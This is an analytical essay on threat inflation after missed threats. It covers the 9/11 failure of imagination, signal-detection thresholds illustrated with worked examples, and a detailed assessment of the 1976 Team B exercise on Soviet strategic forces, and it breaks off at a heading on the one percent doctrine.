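# Threat inflation after missed threats: Team B, the one percent doctrine, Iraq's weapons and AI assessment

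## How can correcting a missed threat lead to a false alarm?

People who assess threats, such as intelligence analysts or engineers testing a new technology, can make two kinds of error. They can miss a real threat by judging it absent or unimportant, or they can raise a false alarm (a false positive) by judging a threat present when it is not. After a bad miss, assessors usually try to imagine more possible threats and become more skeptical of reassurance. Sometimes they overcorrect, becoming so suspicious that they raise a false alarm.

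The best-known possible examples come from American intelligence. In 1976 an outside panel, Team B, argued that the CIA had underestimated the Soviet Union. The "one percent doctrine", which followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, called for treating a small chance of catastrophe as a certainty when deciding how to respond. In a 2002 National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a joint written judgement with dissents noted, US intelligence agencies said that Iraq had weapons it did not have. People who assess the dangers of artificial intelligence now also risk missing a real threat or raising a false alarm.

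### Failure of imagination and threat inflation

A failure of imagination means missing a threat because nobody treated it as a real possibility. The phrase became common in large part because of *Foresight—and Hindsight*, the chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report in which the commissioners looked for the causes of the attacks. They found failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management.

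The word "live" matters in that definition because people in government had thought of the attack. The commissioners called the possibility "imaginable, and imagined". In August 1999 the intelligence office of the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American air safety, listed a suicide hijacking among the things that Osama bin Laden's organisation, al Qaeda, might try. Its analysts rated this unlikely because a suicide mission would leave nobody to bargain for the prisoners al Qaeda wanted freed. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon, but dropped it as unrealistic and a distraction from their main scenario, a war in Korea.

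The 9/11 commissioners found that follow-through was missing. They wanted the government to find a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination", and they took their method from Cold War work on surprise attack. Analysts think through how an enemy might strike and identify the signs that would precede the most dangerous attacks. Agencies then collect intelligence on those signs where they can, and prepare defences. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center had not done this for aircraft. The commissioners believed that if it had, it would soon have noticed that the plotters' main difficulty was finding a suicide operative who could fly a large jet. Flight training would then have been a sign to watch for, and two pieces of news from the summer of 2001 might have stood out: an FBI report of possible terrorist interest in flight training in Arizona, and the arrest of Zacarias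 Moussaoui after suspicious behaviour at a Minnesota flight school.

Not everyone accepts the diagnosis. Petersen (2017), in *Reflections on Readings on 9/11, Iraq WMD, and Detention and Interrogation Program*, a guide for younger intelligence officers, relays the judge Richard Posner's objection that the plot was so grotesque and unprecedented that anyone who urged costly measures against it would have seemed insane. Schmitt, in *Truth to Power?*, doubts that imagination could have made up for thin evidence, since the CIA had no sources inside al Qaeda's leadership. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism chief, told the Commission that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one more speculative theory among tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of threat reports. Posner's objection is strong against costly measures but much weaker against modest ones, such as asking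 FBI offices to report on flight schools.

Threat inflation, the opposite error to missing a threat, means presenting a threat as more likely, larger or nearer than a disinterested reading of the evidence supports. This adapts a definition by the political scientists Thrall and Cramer, in which elites attempt to create concern "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". It is quoted in *High Anxiety*, an essay from the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank sceptical of military intervention. Their definition implies intent, and some threat inflation is certainly deliberate. In 1948 General Lucius Clay, the American commander in Berlin, sent a cable warning that war could come with "dramatic suddenness". He admitted years later that his superiors had asked him for it, although nothing in Moscow's posture pointed to war. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions*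 likens the practice to theatre, with an audience to excite and a policy to sell. The practice continues. Rosenberg's *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (2025) describes persuasion through fear as a long tradition of both American parties and uses China and climate change as examples of its risks.

An analyst shaken by a missed threat may overstate the next one in good faith, so intent is better left out of the definition of threat inflation. Thrall and Cramer compare four competing explanations of threat inflation: realism, domestic politics, psychology and constructivism (roughly, the view that shared ideas shape what people see as a threat). Overcorrection would belong mostly under psychology, and it should explain a particular case better than the other three before anyone accepts it.

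### The threshold and the evidence

Signal detection theory, which grew out of the use of radar to detect aircraft, makes the link between the two errors easy to see. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, recommends it for measuring performance in intelligence work. Analysts must decide how much evidence is enough to issue an alert. The hit rate, H, is the share of real threats that trigger an alert, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of cases without a threat that trigger one. Lowering the amount of evidence required raises both rates.

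Discrimination is how well a method tells real threats from absent ones, wherever the cut-off sits. The usual measure is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who guesses has equal rates of hits and false alarms, and a d′ of zero. Calibration is a separate virtue: the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. McClelland gives the example of Dutch weather forecasters who learned, after a year of stating probabilities, that they forecast bad weather too often. A year later they were markedly more accurate.

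That leaves the decision threshold, the probability at which an organisation acts on a possible threat. McClelland notes that it should depend on the relative costs of the two errors, and the exact rule takes only a few lines to derive. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, L the loss if it is real and nobody acts, C the cost of acting, and r the share of the loss that acting averts. Doing nothing has an expected cost of pL. Acting costs C whatever happens, and leaves an expected loss of p(1 − r)L. So acting is the cheaper course when

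C + p(1 − r)L < pL.

The terms in pL cancel to leave C < prL, or

p > C/(rL).

Suppose a precaution costs $1 million (C) and would avert half (r) of a $60 million loss (L). The threshold probability for acting is C/rL, which is 1/30, or 3.3 per cent. If a disaster elsewhere shows that the loss would be $300 million, the threshold should fall to 1/150, about 0.7 per cent, even though nobody has any reason to think the threat more likely than before. C must include everything lost by acting when there is no threat, such as clerical time for a watch list or lives in a war. If C is greater than rL, the threshold exceeds 1 and no probability justifies acting.

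The same calculation can be used to work out how many attacks a given level of spending would have to prevent to justify its cost. John Mueller and Mark Stewart, whose calculation the Cato Institute cites, found that American homeland security spending of about $75 billion a year after 2001 would have to prevent 300 attacks a year on the scale of the Boston Marathon bombing. That works out at $250 million an attack, so the result depends heavily on the choice of L. Anyone who fears another 11 September more than another Boston will choose a far larger L and conclude that the spending has to prevent far fewer attacks.

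### One thousand candidate threats

Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate threats are real. With the threshold at 3.3 per cent, a reasonably good method catches 7 of the 10 and raises about 50 false alarms among the other 990. One of the three misses does great harm. The organisation responds by lowering its threshold to 0.7 per cent, but its analysts and evidence stay the same.

| | Real threats caught | Misses | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
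|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 3.3% | 7 | 3 | about 50 | 12% |
| Threshold at 0.7%, same evidence | 9 | 1 | about 185 | 5% |
| Better evidence | 9 | 1 | about 50 | 15% |

In the first two rows, the organisation distinguishes real threats from absent ones equally well, with a d′ of about 2.2. Only the errors it makes differ. The figures assume that the evidence for real and for absent threats follows bell curves of equal width. False alarms outnumber hits in every row because absent threats outnumber real ones by 99 to 1.

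Whether it was wrong to lower the threshold depends on how much loss each catch averts. The organisation now acts on 137 more cases, at $1 million each, and catches two more real threats. If each catch averts $30 million, it has spent $137 million to save $60 million. If each averts $150 million, it has saved $300 million for the same spending. The organisation cannot tell which is true from the number of false alarms or from a single painful miss.

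In 2002, a committee of the US National Academies faced nearly the same table when it examined lie detectors as a way to screen government staff. Its report, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (Fienberg, 2002), described a hypothetical agency with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. A setting sensitive enough to catch 8 spies would fail about 1,600 people, nearly all innocent. A setting that failed only about 40 innocent people would catch 2 spies and pass 8. Both settings have a d′ of about 1.8. The committee found neither acceptable and sensibly called for research into better detection methods, since no other setting would have helped.

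The last row of the table shows what better methods would achieve. Catching 9 real threats with only 50 false alarms requires a d′ of about 2.9. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) distinguish sliding along a curve of constant accuracy from moving up to a higher curve. People who dread misses and people who dread false alarms can both welcome the higher curve. Tetlock and Mellers admit that their curves are speculative, because nobody knows how accurate intelligence agencies are now or how much better they could be.

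The 9/11 Commission's method works mainly by improving the evidence. Reports from the flight schools would have given analysts new information, however much evidence they required before issuing a warning. Correcting a failure of imagination therefore need not cause more false alarms. They become a danger when an organisation imagines a scenario and issues a warning without first collecting evidence.

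A correction can also cause false alarms in a subtler way, by increasing the number of threats that analysts consider. Suppose a brainstorming exercise adds another 1,000 threats, stranger than the first thousand, and only one of them is real. If the analysts ask for no more evidence than before, they will raise about 50 more false alarms and have a seven-in-ten chance of catching the real threat. To keep the same probability threshold, they would have to require stronger evidence for the far-fetched threats, which is hard to argue for in an office that was just blamed for dismissing one.

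### Three things that change after a miss

Of the changes that tend to follow a miss, a lower threshold for action is the easiest to defend, because the organisation may have learned something about the size of the loss or how much of it a precaution would avert.

Analysts may also raise the probabilities they state, with no new evidence about the threat in front of them. A miss can itself be evidence if it exposes a blind spot in the method, but it justifies a higher figure only for threats inside that blind spot. Raising other figures can count the fear of another miss twice. If a threat has an honest probability of 0.5 per cent, and an organisation has rightly cut its threshold for acting to 0.7 per cent, it should not act. But if a nervous analyst has doubled the figure to 1 per cent to be safe, the organisation acts, because the fear of another miss has both lowered the threshold and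 raised the probability. Tetlock and Mellers want measures of accuracy that separate judgements of probability from judgements of value, and such measures could expose this kind of error.

The most drastic change is to reverse the burden of proof. When evidence is lacking, an organisation that used to presume safety starts to presume danger until somebody shows safety. Drug regulators do this on purpose, and it works because a manufacturer can run a trial. It works badly with secretive adversaries, because no inspection can prove that a country has hidden nothing. It also leads people to treat a worst-case analysis, which only describes the most harmful possibility the evidence allows, as a finding about what is there.

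Suppose analysts have no useful evidence on half of the same thousand threats, including half of the real ones and half of the absent ones. If they presume danger in those cases, they raise 500 alarms, of which about 495 are false, and the alarms do not help anyone tell real threats from absent ones. Jack Goldsmith, a legal adviser at the Defense Department after the 2001 attacks, recalls something similar in a passage that the Cato Institute quotes. He writes that a lack of usable intelligence, combined with knowledge of what might happen, "produced an aggressive, panicked attitude that assumed the worst about threats".

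### A test for overcorrection

A false alarm that comes after a miss need not come from it. The method in the table raises 50 false alarms on an ordinary day, with no overcorrection anywhere. To blame a particular false alarm on the correction of an earlier miss, one needs four things:

1. There was an earlier miss.
2. The remedy cites it. The people who changed the method, the threshold or the presumption gave the miss as their reason.
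3. Pressure ran in one direction only, so that nobody paid a price for overstating the threat.
4. The result overshot the truth.

The condition about pressure is the most debatable. RAND's *A Perilous Dialogue of Pessimists* (2004) argues that intelligence errors become national controversies when they understate a threat, but not when they overstate one. If that is right, there is always pressure to overstate threats, even without a recent miss. The paper also says that political leaders usually prefer to stress the upside, which offsets some of this pressure. We would then expect overcorrection mainly when leaders are frightened too and no longer offset it.

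Tetlock and Mellers describe "accountability ping-pong", in which one set of critics attacks intelligence agencies for false alarms and another attacks them for misses. An agency blamed for a miss lowers its threshold for warning, gets a reputation for false alarms, and then raises the threshold again, which makes another miss more likely. According to Petersen's summary, Posner lists earlier false alarms that lulled the victim among the common features of successful surprise attacks. Different offices can also move in opposite directions at the same time. McClelland suggests that terrorism analysts came to fear a miss above all, while those who warn about weapons programmes learned from Iraq to hold back.

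It is hard to establish that someone overstated a threat. Someone who gives a threat a 5 per cent chance of being real has made no mistake if it turns out to be absent, since that should happen 19 times in 20. Reviewers have to compare the estimate with what the evidence supported at the time, which is difficult because people who know the outcome tend to exaggerate how clearly they foresaw it.

McClelland offers a case for applying the test. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The Americans had tracked the aircraft without judging it hostile. In July 1988 another American warship in the Gulf, the USS *Vincennes*, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. McClelland thinks it likely that the first disaster had made commanders readier to fire. The case includes both a missed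 threat and a false alarm, but the argument that they are connected rests on the order of events and on laboratory findings that people shift their cut-offs when the consequences of error change. McClelland cites no order or briefing that invoked the *Stark*, and doesn't establish whether anything still pushed commanders to hold their fire. Overcorrection is therefore only a reasonable guess about the *Vincennes*.

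McClelland pairs the missed attacks of 2001 with the false alarm over Iraq in the same way. Applying the test here raises a further difficulty, because more than one miss could explain the false alarm. Petersen reports that the political scientist Robert Jervis thought analysts had "overlearned" an older lesson from 1991, when Iraq's weapons programmes turned out to be much further along than anyone had thought.

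## What did Team B claim in 1976, and was it right?

Through most of the 1960s, American analysts forecast far fewer Soviet intercontinental missiles than the Soviet Union went on to deploy. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the best-known product of the exercise, ends with a history of those forecasts. Team B's members offered that history as evidence that the analysts had misunderstood Soviet aims and still did. They had a point about why those forecasts had been too low, but most of their own estimates were wrong and overstated the danger.

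### The forecasts of the 1960s

Each year the intelligence agencies wrote an NIE on the Soviet forces that could strike the United States, including intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* compares the forecasts in these NIEs, now declassified, with the number of launchers the Soviet Union later had.

| Year of estimate | Forecast for | Launchers forecast | Launchers deployed |
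|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 1969 | 400–700 | 858 |
| 1964 | 1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | 1970 | 500–800 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | 1975 | 500–1,000 | 1,601 |
| 1966 | 1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |

The agencies counted existing launchers well, and their forecasts for the next year or two were close. Their longer-range forecasts were wrong because satellite photographs couldn't help, and they had to guess how many missiles Soviet leaders would want. Air Force intelligence, usually the most pessimistic agency, dissented in 1964 and forecast 600 to 900 launchers for 1970. That was also too low, so a government that believed this forecast would still have been surprised.

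The analysts guessed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack. In 1964 they wrote that they did not expect the Soviet Union to try to match the American total of missiles and bombers, and they held that view for four more years. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, because the United States also wanted mainly to deter and was building more than 1,000 ICBMs.

Something similar had already happened with shorter-range missiles. In February 1960 the agencies thought that the Soviet Union needed about 250 launchers for missiles that could reach Europe and Asia, but it eventually built 709. American analysts called these forces "peripheral" because they could not reach America, but Soviet planners considered them important because NATO had nuclear bombers based near the Soviet Union.

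After Team B reported, intelligence community staff drafted a review of this record. In the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), they blamed the low ICBM forecasts on weak analysis. The forecasters had noticed that the missiles then going into silos were becoming obsolete and that other programmes were competing for money, so they inferred that deployment would soon stop. They had theories about why it would stop but almost no data on what Soviet arms factories could produce.

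By the mid-1970s the low forecasts had become a public issue, largely because the strategist Albert Wohlstetter attacked them in print in 1974. But the agencies had begun to correct their view before any outside panel met. In 1969 they accepted that the Soviet Union wanted at least rough parity with the United States, and in the 1975 estimate they raised the "elusive question" of whether it wanted superiority. Team B acknowledged that the two latest estimates were more realistic.

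### The Board and its three panels

The demand for outsiders came from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of eminent private citizens. In 1975 its members included the physicist Edward Teller, the inventor Edwin Land and the writer and former ambassador Clare Boothe Luce. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), the Board's chairman, the retired admiral George Anderson, wrote to President Ford in August 1975 to propose a "competitive analysis" of Soviet strength. The Board believed the estimates had been understating Soviet progress.

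William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, put the Board off. With the unanimous support of the agency chiefs, he suggested that its members first examine an estimate already under way. They found weaknesses in it and asked again in April 1976. By then George Bush, the future president, had replaced Colby. Bush agreed, and the two sides had settled the ground rules by June.

One outside panel studied Soviet defences against low-flying bombers, another studied the accuracy of Soviet ICBMs, and a third studied Soviet strategic objectives. People who mention Team B today usually mean the objectives panel. The government analysts writing that year's estimate became Team A, although they had started work before the outsiders arrived and covered a much wider subject.

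Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the objectives panel. Its members and advisers included Paul Nitze, who had spent decades in defence policy and arms negotiation; Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency; and Paul Wolfowitz, then at the government's arms control agency. Team B wrote in its introduction that the organisers had picked people "known to take a more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat". Their task was to find out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates allowed.

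The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) contains minutes of that meeting and later ones. On 18 August the members agreed to produce a "lawyer's brief". Pipes remarked that the Board had given them no fixed mandate and that this was perhaps just as well. A week later he told them that if they read the threat differently, they should make the strongest case they could for their view.

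A lawyer's brief works in court because someone competent argues the other side. Pipes planned to have outsiders criticise the draft, but those named in the minutes are Wohlstetter, Teller and John Foster, and the last two sat on the three-man Board committee that had renewed the request for the exercise. The panel had only twelve weeks and admitted that its report suffered from the haste.

The two sides met formally three times after the first drafts were ready. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the meetings on missile accuracy and air defence went well, and both sides made concessions. The meeting on objectives did not go well. The agencies had sent fairly junior specialists to debate famous and practised opponents, and neither side gave much ground on the large questions. Garthoff adds that the exercise ended without a full confrontation between the two views.

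After a senior CIA official refused to declassify the report, the panel's members met on 2 December and discussed how to reach a wide audience. Pipes suggested using the Freedom of Information Act, and Wolfowitz worried that somebody would discredit the panel by leaking selected passages. On 26 December the *New York Times* ran a long account of the affair. The senators never learned who had talked to the press, but they established that one claim in the coverage, that Team B had turned the official estimate "around 180 degrees", was false.

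### How the objectives panel argued

American satellites and listening posts showed what the Soviet Union was building but revealed very little about why. Intelligence analysts needed some idea of that purpose to forecast the Soviet missile force, and Team B argued that they had unknowingly relied on American ideas. Most Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so they thought nuclear weapons were useful only as a deterrent. According to the panel, the analysts assumed that Soviet leaders agreed, a mistake it called "mirror-imaging".

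The panel inferred what Soviet leaders really thought from "soft" evidence: Russian history, Communist doctrine, military writings, and speeches to Soviet audiences. It concluded that the leadership believed it could fight and win a nuclear war and was patiently pursuing world domination. The panel then interpreted each Soviet programme, from bomb shelters to buried command posts, as part of a single plan. The official analysts had judged each programme separately and found it tolerable, so the panel thought they had missed the threat the programmes posed together.

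Team B forecast that within ten years Soviet leaders might expect enough superiority to attempt "direct military challenges to Western vital interests". It added that a period of danger might come earlier, peaking between about 1980 and 1983.

The CIA's reviewers agreed with much of the panel's diagnosis. They found mirror-imaging in past estimates, including the missile forecasts. They wrote that Soviet planners had considered a strategy of pure deterrence under Nikita Khrushchev but dropped it in the mid-1960s for a more traditional one. Evidence of the change was available at the time, but few analysts were studying that kind of material. The reviewers also thought the agencies rarely looked at Soviet programmes as a whole. But they could not find support for the panel's alternative, which they described as "asserted, not documented".

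They were also unpersuaded by the panel's more serious suspicion, that analysts had played down the Soviet build-up to protect détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow, and the related arms talks. The panel pointed out that official views on Soviet missile defence had shifted in step with American policy on it. That correlation was real and deserved an answer, but the direct interventions that Garthoff describes pushed analysts to see a greater threat, not a smaller one. In 1969 Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, pressed the CIA to reconsider its view that a version of the large SS-9 missile did not carry several separately targeted warheads. Within a year or so every agency accepted that it did not.

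The panel's handling of contrary evidence is harder to defend. Soviet leaders had often backed down in confrontations with the United States. The panel attributed this to military weakness and predicted that they would stop backing down as they grew stronger. When Soviet spokesmen told Westerners that nuclear war would destroy both sides, the panel dismissed this as an effort to influence foreigners, but it took belligerent statements to Soviet audiences at face value. Each of these readings is reasonable on its own, and Soviet officials did mislead foreigners. Together, though, the readings meant that a merely cautious Soviet leadership could have said or done very little to change the panel's mind.

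### The submarine detector that nobody had found

The clearest example concerns submarines. American submarines armed with nuclear missiles were the hardest part of the deterrent for the Soviet Union to destroy, because it could not find them in the open ocean. Navies normally track submarines by sound, but Soviet scientists were also working on other methods, such as detecting a submarine's magnetism or wake. In their 1975 estimate, the agencies gave the Soviet Union "little potential" for success in the next ten years.

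Team B objected that this was too confident. The agencies admitted that they knew little about the direction of Soviet research, and the panel was right to say that the chance of success was not zero. Its request for a thorough review by neutral scientists was also sensible. But its members then wrote that the lack of a deployed system was "difficult to understand" considering how much the Soviet Union had spent. They suggested this could mean that the Soviet Union had already deployed some detectors of this kind and would deploy more.

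A short calculation shows what is wrong with that step. Let h be the probability, before anyone looks, that a working detector is in service, and let d be the probability that American intelligence would notice it if it were. If nobody notices anything, the probability that the detector exists becomes

h(1 − d) / (1 − hd).

Suppose h is 20 per cent. If intelligence had an even chance of noticing the detector, the failure to see one lowers the probability to about 11 per cent. If the Soviet Union hid things so well that d was only 10 per cent, the probability falls to about 18 per cent. With perfect concealment it stays at 20 per cent, and it doesn't rise for any value of d.

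Heavy Soviet spending might have justified a higher figure for h in the first place. The failure to see a detector could not justify raising it again, unless failed research programmes usually left visible traces and successful ones did not. The panel did not argue this. It went on to say that, "following this step in logic", it was imprudent to forecast ten years without success. The panel was now basing a forecast on a guess that had begun with "could be", which is a small but clear case of layering.

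Garthoff says the panel found it ominous to have no intelligence on Soviet development of these detectors. That is slightly unfair, because the panel cited plenty of evidence of research and was puzzled only by the lack of a finished system. But he is right that the threat did not arise.

The members did not always reason this way. On 8 September they discussed whether Soviet missiles might fly on unusually low paths, which would shorten the warning of an attack. Nobody had seen such a test. According to the CIA minutes, Wolfowitz suggested that the Soviet Union usually concealed important capabilities. Jasper Welch, an Air Force general on the advisory panel, answered that it had little to gain from hiding this one, and Graham said that the agencies could reasonably expect to detect a test. Welch and Graham were addressing the right questions about missing evidence, which are whether the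 other side has a reason to hide a capability and whether a test of it would be detected. The report does not answer these questions for submarines, though members may have asked them.

### Checking the claims

Garthoff reviewed the panel's claims after most of the records became available and judged that virtually all of its criticisms of the estimate "proved to be wrong". He was hardly neutral, since he had helped to write estimates at the CIA in the late 1950s and later served on the American delegation to the arms talks that Team B distrusted. His figures are better evidence than his overall verdict, because many of them come from declassified estimates and from a critical review the CIA made in 1989 of its own forecasts.

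**The Backfire bomber.** The Backfire was a new Soviet medium bomber, and the agencies disagreed about whether it could attack the United States. Most thought it could fly about 2,800 miles out and return without refuelling. A recent CIA study put that distance at 1,850 to 2,100 nautical miles. Team B replied that the figure hardly mattered because the aircraft could refuel in the air and might cover more than 7,000 miles with two refuellings. It acknowledged evidence that the bomber was meant for use in Europe and Asia. The Soviet Union had few tanker aircraft, crews seldom practised refuelling, and the bombers were not using forward bases on the route to America. Team B still thought the designers might well have intended both roles, and it forecast perhaps 500 Backfires by early 1984.

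The Soviet Union acquired 235 Backfire bombers, and it trained and deployed them for use in Europe and Asia. Team B had the evidence to reach the right answer but gave more weight to what the aircraft might be able to do.

**Missile accuracy.** The accuracy panel examined a narrower question, how precisely Soviet missiles could hit their targets. The United States kept 1,000 Minuteman missiles in hardened silos that only a very close hit would destroy. Halving a warhead's typical miss distance raises its chance of destroying a silo about as much as making the explosion eight times larger. If Soviet missiles were accurate enough, a surprise attack might destroy most of the Minuteman force on the ground.

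According to the CIA minutes of a joint meeting on 9 September, Roland Herbst said that no data existed on the quality of the guidance systems in the new SS-18 and SS-19 missiles. His panel still believed the systems were better than officially estimated. It had some grounds for this, because the agencies had underestimated Soviet accuracy in the early 1970s. But the panel overestimated the accuracy of the two missiles.

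The government's analysts soon made the same mistake. In 1978 the agencies forecast that the Minuteman force would be vulnerable by 1980 or 1981, and politicians began to talk of a "window of vulnerability". Garthoff attributes the mistake to Soviet tests in late 1977 and early 1978 that went better than expected, not to Team B's claims. The error became clear only in 1983, and in the 1984–85 estimate the agencies moved the forecast date of vulnerability to the early 1990s.

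**Military spending.** Team B had good evidence that the Soviet military budget was larger than American intelligence agencies had estimated. A source who had seen the 1970 budget reported a total twice the American estimate for that year, and the agencies had already accepted that they had been badly wrong for a decade or more. Team B inferred from this that the civilian economy did nothing to restrain Soviet strategic forces and was unlikely to do so in the foreseeable future.

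The inference does not follow, because if the same forces cost twice as much as previously thought, they were a heavier burden on the economy, and economic restraint should have looked more likely. Soviet leaders had in fact just slowed the growth of military spending when the panel wrote. The agencies went on estimating growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year until CIA analysts found in 1982 that the true rate since 1976 had been about 2 per cent, with almost no growth in weapons purchases. Over six years, growth at the true rate would raise spending by about 13 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent at the estimated rate.

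**Civil defence.** The panel said that the agencies had neglected Soviet shelters and evacuation plans. The agencies partly agreed, and in the 1976 estimate they called the programme "more extensive and better developed" than they had understood. The panel also thought that the Soviet Union could reach its goal of keeping casualties in a nuclear war below 10 million if it continued its efforts. CIA analysts later modelled an American attack and found that about 85 million Soviet citizens would die at once if the country had made no preparations. If every shelter was full and the cities had been evacuated, there would still be 40 million immediate casualties, including 15 million deaths. These are model estimates that no real attack has tested.

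**Other weapons.** The panel expected the Soviet Union to continue with the SS-16, a mobile ICBM, and feared that it would convert the SS-20, a related missile with a shorter range, into a mobile ICBM too. The Soviet Union deployed no SS-16s, converted no SS-20s, and never fielded the mobile missile defence that had worried the panel.

**Soviet aims.** The panel called the pace of Soviet armament "staggering" and found no twentieth-century parallel except Nazi Germany's rearmament. Garthoff found a closer parallel in the American build-up of a few years earlier. The United States had added 1,060 long-range missiles and bombers between 1963 and 1967, about as many as the 1,050 the Soviet Union added between 1968 and 1972. The Americans then stopped adding missiles and put more warheads on the ones they had, so in 1980 they still led by 9,200 warheads to 6,000. The panel had deliberately left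 American forces out of its report, except for occasional perspective, so its readers had little to compare the Soviet build-up with.

Soviet leaders' beliefs are harder to check. The panel was right that their generals planned for how to fight a nuclear war and wanted to come out ahead if one began. The official estimators said much the same in 1976. But Garthoff knows of no evidence that Soviet leaders ever expected to win such a war. In 1981 Soviet intelligence began a worldwide alert for a surprise attack by the United States, which is hard to reconcile with the confidence the panel described. Ten years after the report, as its forecast period was ending, Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing radical disarmament.

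### The Senate report and the defenders

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its findings in February 1978, long before most of this evidence was available. It considered outside review of the estimates legitimate and wanted more of it. It praised the technical panels but was much more critical of the objectives panel, saying that the panel's membership had predetermined the outcome. The panel had also spent much of its effort on old estimates, although the Board and Bush had agreed that it would write alternatives to parts of the current one. The senators recommended that future panels represent a broad range of opinion and work under closer supervision. They declined to say which side had been right about the Soviet Union.

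Three members of the committee added their own views. Gary Hart, a Democrat from Colorado, called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. He pointed out that the agencies could already dissent, and that the Defense Department had more people on Team A than the CIA or the State Department did. He also objected to basing the estimates on worst-case analysis. He wrote that it had its uses, but that the Director of Central Intelligence owed the president a judgement of what was likely to happen.

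Many intelligence officers throughout the Cold War accepted a serious argument against Hart on this point. They reasoned that underestimating the Soviet Union might bring defeat, while overestimating it would only mean building more forces than the United States needed. But fear of defeat is a reason for a president to act on a low probability, and analysts who also raise the probability because of it count the same fear twice. Garthoff adds that overestimates never just produced extra forces, because those forces gave Soviet leaders reasons to build more.

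Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat, defended the choice of members. He argued that the purpose was to learn why the estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to choose people who had disagreed with them. He suggested that the same reasoning in 1962 would have called for a panel of analysts who had doubted the "missile gap", the false alarm of the late 1950s.

His example weakens his argument. A panel of doubters in 1962 would have been right about the recent past, but it would also have encouraged lower forecasts just before several years in which the agencies forecast too few missiles. Critics chosen because they were right about the last error may not be right about the next one. Moynihan judged estimates by how well they predicted and explained events, and by that test the objectives panel did badly over the following decade.

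Malcolm Wallop, a Republican from Wyoming, made the best objection to the committee's approach. He wrote that nobody can judge the quality of two opposing estimates without asking which is closer to the truth. The accuracy panel's record supports him, because the panel argued constructively with its opponents and was commended by the committee, yet its figures were too high. A fair and constructive process makes errors easier to find but doesn't guarantee a correct estimate. Wallop wanted separate teams that would each make the best possible case from the evidence, but in 1976 only one side had set out to do that.

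Pipes (1986) defended the panel ten years later in *Team B*, an article for the magazine *Commentary*. He blamed American scientists for the belief that nuclear weapons could only deter. He argued that they expected everyone to share their logic and had not bothered to read what Soviet officers wrote for one another. He also argued that after the United States stopped adding launchers in the 1960s, the Soviet Union caught up and then deployed new missiles whose size and accuracy had no conceivable purpose except to destroy the American deterrent. The first argument is the panel's strongest, and the CIA's own reviewers had largely accepted it. The second depends on the accuracy figures that the agencies had withdrawn by the time he wrote.

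The panel still has admirers. *Intelligence Report of Team B*, a recent set of excerpts published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, presents the panel's report as a correction to estimates that had become "divorced from reality", and warns that some of the same mistakes persist. The editors reprint the panel's assurance that it tried to be objective but cut the sentence just before it, in which the panel explained that the organisers had chosen members for their sombre views.

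### Overcorrection or politics?

The three panels deserve different verdicts. There isn't enough evidence to judge the air-defence panel. One of its members told the joint meeting that Soviet defences might let through only 10 to 15 per cent of an American bomber force. Garthoff considers those defences ineffective against American strategic bombers, but no bomber ever tested them. The accuracy panel was right that the agencies had underestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, but its own estimate was too high. The objectives panel explained part of an earlier mistake but introduced a new one.

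The four-part test for overcorrection gives a mixed result for the objectives panel. There was an earlier miss, the remedy cited it at length, and the result overshot. Pressure inside the panel ran in only one direction, because its members were assigned to argue for greater danger and nobody inside was assigned to challenge that case. People outside the panel did push back. The State Department formally dissented from the 1976 estimate because it found even the official text too alarming, and the agencies rejected most of what the panel said. Garthoff thinks the panel's direct effect on later estimates was small.

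The larger difficulty is that the panel's beliefs were older than the missed forecasts. Air Force intelligence had been writing since 1960 that the Soviet Union sought decisive superiority and might use it to start or threaten a war. It held this view both when the agencies were forecasting too many missiles and when they were later forecasting too few. Some members of the Board were also helping to organise a campaign against détente at the time. These people needed the failed forecasts of the 1960s only to persuade others, and Bush probably would not have agreed to the exercise if the estimates had had a better record. Overcorrection therefore helps to explain why the panel got a hearing, but politics, particularly the choice of members, does more to explain its conclusions.

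The agencies' own later estimates may be a better example of overcorrection. Garthoff suggests that they overstated missile accuracy after 1977 "perhaps in part in overcompensation" for having understated it, although the test results alone are enough to explain the error. In every year from 1974 to 1986, the agencies also overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its forces. These errors began two years before Team B met, so the panel cannot have started them, but they followed the low forecasts of the 1960s.

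At the joint meeting on 9 September, a speaker whose name the censors removed from the CIA minutes said that periods of underestimation tended to follow periods of overestimation, and that political pressure contributed to the cycle. He was explaining why the estimates had been too low. Nobody in the released minutes asks whether the next period of overestimation had begun.

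## Is it sensible to treat a one percent chance as a certainty?

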